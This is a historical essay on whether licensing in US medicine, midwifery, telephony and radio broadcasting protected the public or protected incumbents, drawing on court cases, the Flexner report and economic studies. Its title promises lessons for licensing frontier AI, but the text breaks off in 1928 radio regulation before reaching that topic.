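# How licensing protected incumbents in telephony, broadcasting and the professions, and what that implies for licensing frontier AI

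## States license doctors and midwives, 1870s to 1930s

For much of the nineteenth century, almost anyone in the United States could call himself a doctor and treat patients for money. Some colonies and early states had licensed physicians, but they generally let unlicensed ones practice too. From the 1870s, state laws usually required a license to practice. *Specialization and Regulation* (Law and Kim, 2004) reports that five states had a medical licensing law by 1870, fifteen more passed one in the following decade, twenty-two in the 1880s and the last six in the 1890s. States also began licensing other trades, and by the middle of the twentieth century they had more than 1,200 licensing statutes for at least 75 occupations, including embalming.

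The Illinois Medical Practice Act of 1877 was the model for state medical licensing. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) recount in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* that the act covered anyone practicing medicine "in any of its departments" and created a State Board of Health to issue licenses. The board could examine practitioners who had not graduated from a recognized medical institution. Within about a year, the board estimated that the act had driven at least 1,400 "non-graduates" out of the state.

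Members of these boards came largely from the occupation itself. *Promoting a More Adaptable Physician Pipeline*, a Regulatory Transparency Project policy paper that favors easier entry, describes the medical profession as having in effect regulated itself ever since, through the boards and the bodies that certify schools. Physicians were probably the only people in 1880 who could tell a competent physician from a quack, so self-regulation does not prove bad faith. But it did mean that board members were often judging their future competitors.

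### Dent v. West Virginia

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889) concerned a man who was already practicing medicine when the state introduced its licensing requirement. West Virginia's statute, in its 1882 form, offered three ways to qualify. A graduate of a "reputable" medical college could show the diploma to the State Board of Health and receive a certificate. Someone who had practiced in the state continuously for the ten years before March 8, 1881 could file an affidavit to that effect. Everyone else had to pass an examination before members of the board. Anyone who practiced without a certificate faced a fine of $50 to $500, a month to a year in jail, or both. The law exempted doctors from other states who came in for a particular case.

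Dent had practiced in Newburg since 1876 and made a good living, but he had only about half the years he needed for the exemption. He held a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati (eclectic physicians favored herbal remedies). The board members for his district rejected it because the college did not meet the board's definition of reputable. He did not take the examination. A jury convicted him on agreed facts, and the court fined him $50.

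His counsel argued that an established practice was property, just as a house was, and that West Virginia had taken it without due process of law. Justice Stephen Field, writing for the Court, agreed that a calling has value and that a state may not take it away arbitrarily. But he held that a state may set conditions to protect the public from ignorance and fraud, even strict ones, as long as they suit the profession and a person can meet them through reasonable study. This reasoning suited medicine because everyone may need a doctor, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that a doctor has, so patients must rely on a license from somebody who can.

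Dent relied on two earlier cases in which the Court struck down loyalty oaths. One oath had barred a Missouri priest from preaching, and the other had kept a former Confederate from practicing law. Field held that neither case applied, because the oaths concerned past conduct that had no bearing on fitness for the work. He added that state courts could correct a board's unfair treatment of an applicant, and that Dent was in a weak position to complain of the board's judgment because he had never taken its examination. The University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, on the historian James Mohr's book about the case, presents the ruling as constitutionally ratifying licensed physicians as a new legal profession.

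The ten-year clause drew no scrutiny. Dent had no reason to attack it, since his problem was that it was too narrow to cover him. Yet it is hard to reconcile with Field's argument. Ten years in practice show that a doctor has kept his patients, and Field himself held that patients are poor judges of doctors. An untrained man who had practiced for eleven years in Newburg could continue by filing an affidavit, while a man with twenty years of practice in Ohio and no diploma had to go before the board. Such exemptions, usually called grandfathering, have a decent rationale, because legislatures hesitate to ruin people in mid-career, but they also spare those already in the market requirements that everyone who comes later must meet. Anderson and colleagues note that some midwifery laws of the next few decades likewise exempted women from the new requirements if they had practiced for a set number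 of years.

### From examining doctors to approving schools

When a law admits graduates of reputable colleges, someone has to decide which colleges are reputable. West Virginia's board wrote its own definition. Anderson and colleagues assembled data for each state in each year from 1900 to 1940, and in 96 percent of those state-years, boards could refuse graduates of "inferior" medical schools.

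The standard increasingly came from the profession's national body, the American Medical Association (AMA), whose Council on Medical Education agreed on a model curriculum in 1905. The AMA could not close a school, but a state board could make the school's diploma worthless, which had much the same effect. According to the University of Houston's *The Flexner Report*, physicians at the time worried about the quality of care and about competition from people without adequate training, and the AMA asked the Carnegie Foundation to investigate the schools. The foundation's trustees authorized the study in November 1908 and gave the job to Abraham Flexner, an educator. The introduction to *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (Flexner, 1910) blamed the way the country organized medical training for turning it into a business.

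Flexner covered 155 schools. Entry standards were low, and only 16 of the schools required two years of college before entry, according to Wikipedia's article *Flexner Report*. He wanted every school to require this, followed by four years of medical school. He also wanted for-profit schools to close or join universities, because a proper independent school would have to charge too much to break even. By Schmick's (2022) count in *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution*, Flexner recommended closing all but 28 of the American schools.

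Given the dates, the report cannot have caused everything that happened next. National History Day's *Public Reaction*, a student history site, quotes figures from E. Richard Brown's *Rockefeller Medicine Men* (1979).

| Year | Medical schools in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1904 | 166 |
| 1910 | 133 |
| 1915 | 104 |
| 1929 | 76 |

The number of medical schools fell by 62 between 1904 and 1915, and 33 of those schools had gone by 1910, when the report came out. Schmick therefore treats 1905 to 1915 as a single era of rising standards, in which closures and mergers cut the number of schools by about 40 percent, with the report as its culmination. By 1920, 92 percent of American medical schools required the two years of college.

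As a result, medical schools turned away more people than the licensing examination did. Law and Kim cite figures from an older study by Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets showing that between 1926 and 1941 medical schools accepted only about 60 percent of applicants, while about 96 percent of those who took the examination passed. Law and Kim still hold the licensing rules responsible, arguing that schools built them into their own admissions.

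The closures were much more severe for Black students. Seven medical schools for Black students were open when Flexner made his survey, and he recommended keeping two, Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville. Only those two survived the first wave of closings. In a passage reproduced in the Washington University School of Medicine's *Flexner Report on Medical Education published*, he wrote that Black people had to receive medical training "not only for his sake but for ours", because hookworm and tuberculosis passed from Black patients to white neighbors. The graduates were to work mainly in hygiene, as "sanitarians". *Revisiting black medical school extinctions in the Flexner era* (2012), an article in a medical history journal, addresses the charge of racism and traces the idea of this limited role to the Black schools themselves, which bears on Flexner's motives but not on how many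 schools closed.

### Quality or monopoly

Law and Kim open with a story from a 1952 report by the Council of State Governments. Some tradesmen requested a licensing law from a midwestern governor. He asked whether they wanted to protect the public or to shut out competitors and raise prices, and they said they were interested in "a little of each".

Economists have mostly believed that the motive for licensing was to restrict competition. Law and Kim object that the usual evidence also fits the view that licensing guarantees skill. If licensing works as a cartel, fewer people enter the trade and those inside earn more. But entry also falls and earnings also rise if licensing guarantees skill in a market where buyers cannot judge it for themselves, because bad practitioners leave and the better ones who remain can charge more. Quality should rise if licensing guarantees skill, and stay flat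 or fall if it works as a cartel.

Their test, published in revised form in a journal in 2005, first estimated what made states license eleven occupations, from physicians and lawyers to barbers and plumbers, sooner between 1880 and 1930. They used the share of people living in towns as a proxy for buyers' ignorance, since town dwellers hire strangers and cannot rely on local reputation, and the number of practitioners per head as a proxy for the trade's political weight. Across the eleven occupations together, both factors led states to license sooner. When each occupation was tested separately, urbanization mattered for physicians, lawyers, architects and veterinarians, and the size of the trade mattered for eight occupations, including physicians.

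That result seems to support the cartel account more than Law and Kim allow. They answer that honest practitioners gain from a law that removes quacks, so lobbying fits either account. That is reasonable, but their argument then depends on urbanization, which is a loose measure because professionals may also find it easier to organize in cities. Law and Kim raise this difficulty themselves, but the check they report covers only the occupations in which urbanization had shown no effect.

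Law and Kim next looked at entry and found that licensing slowed the growth of four occupations between censuses: architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians. For physicians and dentists, the effect appears only after a statistical correction, needed because larger occupations tended to be licensed sooner. They found no clear effect for six other occupations, and the number of beauticians grew faster under licensing. Apart from architects, the occupations that became harder to enter were those in which members of the public hire the practitioner directly and a mistake can be disastrous. This is some evidence that licensing protected the public rather than incumbents (the people or firms already in a market), since barbers would have gained as much from restricting entry. But barbers may simply have lacked the means to do so, and Law and Kim concede that the early requirements were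 often weak or badly enforced.

Medicine provides more evidence, because seven separate requirements can be tracked as states adopted them. The first licensing law, the board and the examination had no measurable effect on the number of doctors. Requiring two years of college was associated with 0.28 fewer physicians per 1,000 people, and requiring a four-year medical degree with 0.09 fewer. So it was the schooling rules that limited the number of doctors, and they were also the rules most likely to produce better ones.

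Friedman and Kuznets found that physicians earned more than dentists even after allowing for physicians' longer training, and they attributed the gap to licensing. Law and Kim disagree. They used the same survey, for 1929 to 1932, and found that doctors in states with stricter rules earned no more, whether in dollars or relative to dentists. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because by 1929 the states differed in only three of the seven requirements, and the survey covers the start of the Depression. More important, a nationwide shortage of doctors would raise incomes in strict and lax states alike, so a comparison between states would miss it.

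Law and Kim found that states with stricter licensing had lower maternal, infant and appendicitis death rates, which a well-trained doctor of the time could help reduce. Death rates from cancer and diabetes showed no difference, and neither did the overall death rate. This pattern is what we would expect if licensing raised doctors' skill, but the effects seem surprisingly large. Each added requirement was associated with about one fewer maternal death per 1,000 births, when the national rate was only about seven. Law and Kim had maternal death data for just two years, 1920 and 1930, and Anderson and colleagues object that with so little data, something else could have produced the result.

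Stricter licensing went with more malpractice suits reaching the appeals courts, probably because a licensed profession has a recognizable standard of care to which patients can hold a doctor. This lends some support to the skill account, since physicians detested these suits and would not have wanted more of them if they had designed the rules purely for their own benefit. They may well have failed to foresee this effect, however.

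### Midwives

The clearest evidence that early licensing saved lives comes from midwifery. At the start of the twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, so researchers can link a death to one kind of practitioner, which is seldom possible in a modern hospital. Before a state passed its licensing law, its midwives had generally worked under no rules.

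Anderson and colleagues collected maternal deaths by state for every year from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began to license midwives. They had figures from before and after licensing for 18 of those states. They compared the change in death rates in states that adopted a law with the change in states that did not over the same years. They controlled for population, other health policies, and deaths from typhoid and tuberculosis, which were signs of bad water and milk. Licensing cut maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or about 44 per 100,000 births from an average near 650. One estimate is that midwives attended 40 percent of births before the First World War. If so, deaths among their own patients fell by about 18 percent.

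Further checks support the result. Maternal deaths were not already falling faster in states that were about to pass a law. Licensing was also not associated with fewer deaths from tetanus or from blood poisoning outside childbirth, which should have fallen too if the real cause were a general improvement in cleanliness. In city records for 1900 to 1917, licensing was associated with a 6.7 percent fall in maternal deaths under the most demanding specification.

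States set different requirements for a midwife's license. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence, with no examination. California, Washington and Wisconsin required both a diploma from a midwifery school and an examination. In states that required only some basic instruction from a public health nurse or county officer, maternal deaths still fell by about 5 percent. The estimate for states that required a diploma is larger, but the data are also consistent with the two kinds of requirement working equally well. A good part of the benefit may have come from simple practices, such as washing hands and knowing when to send for a doctor. North Carolina required midwives to wash their hands years before it required them to hold a license.

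These laws saved mothers' lives, even though a rival profession pushed for them partly on a false charge. Doctors led the campaign against midwives and blamed them for childbed fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery outright. Yet studies from those same years found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among mothers attended by a trained midwife. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political power to respond. Inferring the laws' effects from their backers' motives would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion in this case.

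### Fewer doctors, fewer deaths

Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the closing of medical schools in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*. They measured every American county's exposure to closures, using its distance from each closed school, the number of graduates the school had produced and the year it closed. Closures within 300 miles left a county with 4 percent fewer physicians per head, even after some doctors had moved in and others had delayed retirement. Infant mortality nevertheless fell by 8 percent and other mortality by 4 percent, most likely because the missing doctors were bad ones.

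The exact percentages deserve some caution. Two years earlier, *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment*, a set of slides by Clay, Miller and colleagues (2023), counted closures within 200 miles and put the fall in infant mortality at 4.2 percent, an effect in the same direction. The slides also give some detail on who filled the gap. By 1930 the average county had 10 percent fewer young physicians, and the number of practical nurses, who had less training than professional nurses, had grown faster where more schools had closed.

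On this evidence, both the cartel account and the skill account were true. The 4 percent fall in physicians supports the first, because the closures restricted supply and the remaining doctors faced less competition, while the death rates support the second. Licensing boards were not solely responsible for the closures, so the study measures the effects of the whole reform of medical education, not just licensing.

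Flexner's report came close to testing whether it would have been enough to tell patients which schools were bad and let them choose, since it published scathing verdicts on schools whose graduates were already in practice. Andrews (2022), in *Reporting versus Reputation*, used the report to study whether patients switch doctors on expert advice, and found that the main obstacles were patients' existing beliefs and doctors' established reputations. This gives some support to Field's view that patients need more than information, but it also means that established doctors had considerable protection that did not come from the law.

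A fall in the average death rate does not show whether licensing shut out whole groups. For midwives, separate evidence mostly suggests that it did not. Anderson and colleagues found no drop after licensing in the number of professional midwives, including those who were Black or foreign-born, although they could not count the untrained women who helped at neighbors' deliveries. A 2009 study by Law and Mindy Marks, which they cite, found that licensing made women, especially nonwhite women, more likely to work as midwives.

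The record is worse among physicians. *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019) reports that women made up more than 10 percent of practicing physicians in some cities by 1900, and that their national share then declined, which historians often connect with the closing of schools. According to an undated report in Time, from the years when Howard and Meharry were the only two medical schools for a Black population of ten million, each graduated about 50 students a year. Better training for doctors did not require so few Black graduates. The white schools that survived could have met every one of Flexner's standards while admitting more Black students, but together they graduated about 25 Black students a year.

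## Telephone competition gives way to a regulated monopoly, 1894 to 1934

By 1934, a company that wanted to build an interstate telephone line had to show that the public needed it, whereas a doctor who wanted a license had to show that he was competent. Public need is much harder to show where another company already runs a line. Forty years earlier there was no such requirement, and the main legal barrier to entry was Alexander Graham Bell's patents, which courts had read so broadly that nobody outside his company could lawfully make a telephone. The second of his two fundamental patents expired on January 30, 1894.

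From then on, a newcomer needed only money and a franchise, a kind of license from a city to run wires through its streets. Roughly 6,000 independent companies started up in the following years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Mueller (1989), in *The Telephone War*, a dissertation that draws heavily on AT&T's archives, describes how the independents began in the small towns and farm districts that Bell (AT&T and the local companies it controlled) had neglected, then moved into Bell's cities.

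The country had about 270,000 telephones in 1894 and about six million in 1907. Over the same years Bell's market share fell from 95 to 49 percent (Pai 2013, *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*). Its average return on investment dropped from 46 percent in the late 1800s to 8 percent by 1906 (Thierer 1994, *Unnatural Monopoly*). *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States* (Wallsten 2007) cites estimates that prices fell by nearly half, and that the number of telephones grew by 20 to 30 percent a year after Bell's patents expired, compared with 6.3 percent before. The jump is too sudden to owe much to rising incomes, though some of the growth would probably have come anyway.

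Cities at first used their licensing power to bring in competitors. Indianapolis gave a new company a franchise in 1898 on condition that it charge businesses no more than $40 a year and households no more than $24, about half of Bell's rates. The franchise would become void if the company merged with a competitor. By January 1906 the new company had 9,354 subscribers in the city and Bell had 7,670. But Washington and Cincinnati never licensed a competitor, and Chicago turned down two applicants after long hearings and regulated Bell's rates instead.

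The low rates later caused financial trouble. Many independents had paid out as profit money they should have saved to replace worn equipment. They also discovered that each subscriber cost more to serve as an exchange grew, because operators had to be able to connect each new subscriber to all the existing ones. By 1906, independents in St. Louis, Cleveland, Indianapolis and many other cities were asking for rate increases of 20 to 50 percent.

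### Two telephones on one wall

The rival networks in a town usually did not connect, which people called dual service. Between 1902 and 1910, more than half of American cities with over 5,000 people had competing exchanges. Anyone who wanted to reach every subscriber had to pay for two telephones. In Louisville, roughly one household subscriber in ten did so, compared with 30 to 50 percent of doctors, lawyers and druggists. In 1913 the Hotel Oregon in Portland had an independent company's telephones in its 400 rooms and 45 Bell telephones in its public areas. The two switchboards stood in the same room but were not connected, so a guest who wanted to call a Bell subscriber had to walk down to the lobby.

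Bell refused to connect with the independents because it hoped to isolate them, but the independents' state associations also expelled members who connected with Bell. Mueller argues that these refusals made competition fiercer. A network was worth more if it reached more people, so each side rushed to sign up subscribers and towns before the other. Farmers, whom Bell had ignored for years, could now bargain with both sides, and Bell's company in Kentucky, Tennessee, Louisiana and Mississippi offered, for $2 a year, to connect lines that farmers had built themselves.

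Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, wanted a single telephone system. His slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service", and "universal service" then meant that every subscriber could reach every other, not that every home had a telephone. Vail argued in AT&T's annual reports that a network becomes more valuable to each subscriber as others join, because people cannot predict whom they will need to call. Two separate networks were therefore poor substitutes for each other, since each gave access to different people and a customer had to pay for both or go without reaching some of them. Vail also thought that connecting exchanges across the country required common equipment and methods, and therefore common control. Since a monopoly would have no rivals to discipline it, he accepted that government should regulate its rates and service.

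Most of this reasoning was sound, but the need for common methods was a weak argument for common control. Separate companies can follow the same technical standards, as Bell's long-distance rivals later did.

Vail also had less public-spirited reasons to accept regulation. *The Competitive Years*, a dissertation chapter, quotes him in 1906 relaying an adviser's view that public control was inevitable and that the company would get easier terms by agreeing to it early. He preferred state regulation to city regulation. A hostile city council could do great damage, because New York and Chicago alone produced 30 to 35 percent of Bell's earnings, which helped pay for rural expansion.

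### State commissions

By Wallsten's count, only one state, Louisiana, had an agency with authority over telephone companies in 1902. By 1913, 39 states did, many of which had extended the powers of an existing railroad commission. These agencies had some combination of powers to set rates, order companies to connect, approve mergers and control entry.

States controlled entry with the certificate of public convenience and necessity, a license that a company could get only by showing that the public needed its service. AT&T surveyed the state laws in 1913, and Wallsten's tabulation of the survey lists 15 states, plus the District of Columbia, where a company needed a certificate before it could obtain a franchise.

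Ohio's commission turned down newcomers whenever it had the authority. In 1912 it refused a company permission to serve the village of New Washington, although the company offered lower rates than the incumbent and had the village government's support. Another company asked to enter a neighbor's territory because the neighbor had let its equipment decay. The commission replied that this did not justify competition, since anyone could file a complaint and the commission could order repairs. A rule applied this way protects incumbents, including those that serve their customers badly.

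Some independent telephone companies also benefited from regulation. According to *The Competitive Years*, the independents' national association supported Vail's plan because regulation would give its members exclusive territories too. But independents in New York opposed commission regulation in 1909 because they thought the commission was prejudiced against competition.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

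Vail was meanwhile buying up independents, and by 1913 this had brought AT&T lawsuits in almost every state, a threat of federal antitrust prosecution, and a campaign by the Postmaster General for government ownership. On December 19, 1913, AT&T's vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the Attorney General, promising that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing independents, and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), the President told his Attorney General that he was pleased to see the company adjust to "the conditions of competition".

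The offer to connect was worth very little to independent companies. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and an independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents per call on top of the normal charge. Its subscribers could then call Bell's subscribers, who could not call them back. Mueller found no evidence that any sizable independent accepted the offer.

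The promise to stop buying mattered more, at least for a few years. *Monopoly Asserted*, from History of Computer Communications, reproduces AT&T's figures for how many telephones Bell bought from independents and how many it sold to them. The table rounds these figures to the nearest thousand.

| Year | Telephones bought | Telephones sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 136,000 | 43,000 |
| 1913 | 19,000 | 17,000 |
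| 1914 | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| 1915 | 34,000 | 15,000 |
| 1916 | 31,000 | 16,000 |
| 1917 | 132,000 | 10,000 |
| 1918 | 104,000 | 112,000 |
| 1919 | 57,000 | 70,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 | 8,000 |
| 1921 | 157,000 | 44,000 |

Bell's purchases of competing systems had already collapsed in 1913, before Kingsbury wrote his letter, so the threat of prosecution probably did as much to curb them as the promise in his letter. Purchases jumped again in 1917, when the Justice Department decided that Bell could buy a competing system if it sold the same number of telephones to independents elsewhere. The numbers of telephones bought and sold balanced only in 1918 and 1919.

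Even a balanced exchange ended competition in the towns involved. In western New York, Bell took over Buffalo and the independent took Rochester and Jamestown. Bell's national share did not rise, but subscribers in all three cities were left with only one company. Pai, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), said that the commitment preserved competitors but not competition. He called it regulatory capture, meaning that the industry had steered regulation toward its own interest. He is right about the effect, but capture may be too simple an explanation. The Justice Department generally approved these exchanges when local officials and the public supported them, as they often did. It mistakenly tracked Bell's national share instead of whether each town still had a second company, which was what mattered to subscribers.

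### Willis-Graham and section 214

The federal government ran the telephone system for a year from August 1918 as a wartime measure, and it raised long-distance rates by 20 percent in under six months. When it returned the companies to private control, about 1,000 places still had competing exchanges. Antitrust law and the Kingsbury Commitment hindered efforts to merge them.

Congress removed both obstacles with the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which Bell and the independents supported. The act exempted a telephone merger from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, found that the merger would benefit subscribers and the public. Graham, one of the sponsors, told Congress that most people who had considered the matter preferred a single system in each community, "even though it may be at an advanced rate".

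The ICC approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions that came before it between 1921 and 1934. This approval rate overstates the ICC's leniency, since state authorities had to approve a merger first and companies seldom file applications they expect to lose. But the ICC was not a strict supervisor. It considered only four rate cases in the 24 years after Congress gave it authority over interstate telephone rates in 1910. In 1922 AT&T promised the independents that it would buy more of them only where public convenience or its own special interests required it. The next year it bought 124,611 telephones and sold 3,386. Bell's share of the country's telephones rose from 64 percent in 1921 to 83 percent in 1939, according to Broadband Breakfast.

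The Communications Act of 1934 moved interstate telephone regulation from the ICC to the new FCC. Under section 214 of the act, a company needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity before it could build or extend an interstate line. The stated aim was to prevent wasteful duplication. This makes sense for a regulated monopoly, because regulators set its rates to cover its investment and its customers therefore pay for any unneeded line. But section 214 also applied to newcomers, who would lose their own money on an unneeded line. The section came too late to have created Bell's monopoly. It was important because the FCC could later use it to refuse rivals that wanted to enter long distance.

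### Did regulators slow the spread of telephones?

Wallsten tried to measure the effect of the state commissions. He took the number of telephones per person in each state from the censuses of 1902, 1907 and 1912, and matched it with AT&T's surveys of state regulation from 1911 and 1913. His main regressions compare each state with itself over time and allow for changes that affected the whole country.

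Telephones spread more slowly in states with a regulator, and the gap widened with the regulator's age. Each additional year was associated with about 0.003 fewer telephones per person. After ten years that would be 0.03 fewer, about half the period's average of roughly 0.06. But states where the regulator had to approve mergers had about 0.03 more telephones per person. Wallsten suggests that merger review may have kept Bell from buying its rivals as quickly. This would fit his finding that states with more concentrated markets had fewer telephones.

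The paper is a draft, and these are correlations. Southern states were the first to regulate telephones and also had the fewest telephones. Comparing each state with itself removes any permanent difference between the South and elsewhere, but if southern states were falling further behind for other reasons, that would still look like an effect of regulation. The effect of a regulator's age also loses statistical significance when the paper adds a measure of competition, which it could do only for 1907 and 1912. The dates are uncertain too, because the paper's table shows Mississippi and North Carolina gaining authority over telephones before 1902, while the paper counts only one state with that authority in 1902.

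The merger result is also questionable because most of the states with merger review gained authority over telephones only in 1910 or later, so the rule had at most two years to work there before the 1912 census. It is unlikely to have added three telephones per hundred people in that time. More likely, the states that adopted the rule were those where telephones were already spreading quickly.

The largest gap on licensing is that Wallsten recorded which states required entry certificates but did not test the certificates' effect. Nearly all of those states also required approval for mergers, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the two rules using his data.

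### Who made the monopoly?

Thierer argues that government ended telephone competition, which had flourished as soon as it was legal. In his account, commissions refused to let companies build where another already operated, encouraged companies to exchange territories, and averaged rates. He considers rate averaging the crucial factor. City and long-distance callers paid more than their service cost to keep rural rates low, so a newcomer in the countryside had to undercut a subsidized price.

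Mueller agrees with him that the early telephone business was not a natural monopoly, which is an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Their reason is that large exchanges cost more per subscriber than small ones. But Mueller gives much more weight to people's wish to reach everyone on a single telephone. In Buffalo, Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers as its independent rival. The independent installed automatic switching and advertised its lower rates, but its subscribers kept leaving for the larger network. Kentucky's constitution banned mergers between competing telephone companies until 1917, when 63 percent of voters approved an exemption.

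This account explains the timing better. Bell's share began to climb after 1907, when most states had no telephone commission, and dual service was losing support in large cities where rivals already had franchises. Mueller also traces subsidized household and rural rates back to the competitive years, when both sides priced low to attract subscribers. If he is right, regulators preserved these subsidized rates rather than introducing them, and the factor Thierer calls crucial explains much less.

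Thierer better explains why the monopoly reached so far and lasted so long. Small companies were still applying to serve villages and farm districts in the 1910s, and commissions rejected their applications. Mueller himself says that competition remained workable in these places and that commissions ended it out of ideology.

The argument from users' wishes also has a gap, because two connected companies would have let users reach everyone just as well as a monopoly. In 1915, Los Angeles voters favored making the two local systems connect, by 63,194 to 14,921. A city engineer had already reported that the connection would cost $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, or about a third of the companies' combined revenue. The city then used its licensing power to require a monopoly, which Indianapolis had once used a license to forbid, by refusing to renew Bell's franchise unless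 the systems merged.

The demand for a single system also came mainly from business. In a 1916 survey in Los Angeles, all 50 businessmen said they had trouble reaching people on the other system, but 17 of the 50 housewives said they had no trouble. About 88 percent of the region's subscribers paid for only one telephone, and for them dual service was the cheapest arrangement.

Elsewhere the law was unsettled. California's supreme court struck down an order to connect in 1913 as confiscation of property, while Wisconsin's upheld one in 1916. Bell also had its own reasons for resisting connection. In Kentucky, its managers planned to hold out until people tired of having two systems and accepted a merger with higher rates. I think users were only partly responsible for the monopoly, because they wanted a single network, and it was the actions of Bell, the courts and the commissions that led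 to one company running it.

Better evidence could show more clearly why dual service ended. If certificates were the main cause, it should have ended sooner in towns where a commission could refuse entry than in similar towns where it could not, and the commissions' files should contain many refused applications. If users' wish for a single network was the main cause, dual service should have ended at about the same time in both groups of towns. In a few places, such as Janesville, Wisconsin, in 1914, a commission ordered rival local exchanges to connect. If the rivals in those places went on competing for years, that would show that people could have had a single network without a monopoly.

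## Radio and television channels are handed out, 1912 to 1952

A second radio station could ruin the first one's broadcasts, whereas a second telephone company in a town might waste money but did not stop the first company's telephones from working. A radio receiver picks up any signal that reaches it on the frequency it is tuned to, so listeners could hear two programs at once. Transmitters of the 1920s also drifted, so two stations on the same nominal frequency were usually slightly apart, and listeners heard the difference as a whistle, called a heterodyne. After dark the upper atmosphere reflects radio waves back to the ground hundreds of miles away, so a station could spoil reception in places where nobody could make out its own programs. Some rule therefore had to fix who could use which frequency, where and at what hours, but many rules could have done this, and they would have favored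 different people.

### Free licenses and a trade in stations

The Radio Act of 1912 required private operators to get a license from the Secretary of Commerce. Congress wrote the law with telegraph messages in mind, and there was plenty of room for them on the spectrum, so licenses were free and gave no exclusive right to a frequency. Regular broadcasting began in November 1920, at a Pittsburgh station whose owner, Westinghouse, wanted to sell receivers. By the end of 1922 the country had 576 stations. The Commerce Department had put more than 500 of them on a single frequency and left them to divide the hours among themselves (Hazlett 1990, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*).

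Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, began refusing new licenses. In 1923 a federal court held that he had no power to refuse them, because Congress had given him no standard for choosing among applicants. The court held that he could still set each station's frequency and hours. Hoover opened about 70 channels that year and gave the clearest ones to large broadcasters such as AT&T and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). When these channels filled up, he made stations share time, then answered applications very slowly. By the end of 1925 he had stopped issuing licenses.

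A newcomer could still buy a station, because the department let the license pass to whoever bought the equipment. The Chicago Tribune bought one for $50,000 in 1924. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free license instead, and in January 1926 the department replied that every frequency was taken. Morris Ernst of the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that the federation would have had to pay $250,000 for a station. That September, AT&T sold the New York station WEAF to RCA for $1 million, but only $200,000 of that was for the equipment. Some of the other $800,000 presumably paid for the audience WEAF had built up, but much of it was rent, the extra income a business can earn because others cannot enter its market.

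### The breakdown of the law

Hoover's system collapsed in April 1926. Zenith, a Chicago broadcaster, had deliberately used a frequency the department had not assigned to it, and a federal court ruled that Hoover had no authority over frequencies or hours either. This contradicted the 1923 ruling, and Hoover could have appealed. Instead, he asked for an opinion from the acting attorney general, who sided with Zenith on July 8. The department now had to license everyone who applied, and stations could choose their own frequency, power and hours.

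By December about 75 new stations had started up and about as many had changed frequency. Mishkind's *The Great Frequency Move of 1928* reports that eleven Los Angeles stations deliberately broadcast over one another in an "Interference Hour" to show how bad the interference could get.

One of the stations that suffered was the Tribune's WGN, which had more than 500,000 listeners, according to Moultry's case summary, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*. WGN broadcast at 990 kilocycles (now called kilohertz), and in September 1926 another Chicago station moved to within 40 kilocycles of it. The Tribune sued in an Illinois court. The defendant replied that 40 kilocycles was enough separation and that any remaining noise came from listeners' poor receivers.

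In November Judge Francis Wilson ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles from the Tribune's frequency until a full hearing. He reasoned that the Tribune had spent money on its station and taught the public where to find it, much as a firm builds up goodwill in a trade name, and that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". The *Oak Leaves* decision treated prior use as a kind of property claim. This also favored incumbents, who would have received their frequencies for free. But a newcomer could have claimed any empty frequency without persuading a regulator that the public needed another station.

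The order was only temporary and came from one trial court. Other states' courts were free to ignore it, and a station in one state could interfere with reception in several others. Still, Congress acted quickly, and in December 1926 it passed a resolution requiring broadcasters to sign away any claim to own a frequency. The Radio Act of February 23, 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission with one member from each of five zones. The commission could grant a license if this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The wording resembled that of the telephone certificates, and it gave the commission the power to refuse licenses, which Hoover had lacked.

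### How the commission chose

In April 1927, in one of its first decisions, the Federal Radio Commission decided not to widen the broadcast band, which ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles. The band had room for 96 channels spaced ten kilocycles apart, six of them reserved for Canada. In July 1927, according to the commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928), 698 stations held licenses for the other 90.

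The commission sent stations back to their old Commerce Department frequencies. It held that when two stations had otherwise equal claims, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the better right. This was close to the rule in *Oak Leaves*, except that the commission could override it. But claims were rarely equal, because the commission also gave credit for good equipment, money, trained staff and a full day's programs, which large commercial stations were more likely to have.

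In March 1928 Congress ordered the commission to give each zone an equal share of licenses, channels, hours and power. Southern members had complained that their region had too few stations. That May, in General Order 32, the commission named 164 stations whose value it doubted and told each to show that staying on the air would serve the public. Ninety-one of the 164 were in the midwestern zone, which had the most stations. The commission held the hearings in Washington in July.

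Eighty-one stations escaped any adverse action. Twelve had their power cut, 4 went on probation, 5 survived through mergers, and 62 lost their licenses. The commission ruled against only 26 of those 62, since 32 had defaulted by not appearing and 4 had surrendered their licenses. Some of the stations that didn't appear may have been close to shutting down anyway, but a hearing in Washington could easily have cost more than a small station in Nebraska could afford. In all, the commission acted against 83 stations in 1928, and Hazlett has probably confused this figure with license refusals when he writes that it refused to renew 83 licenses in July 1927.

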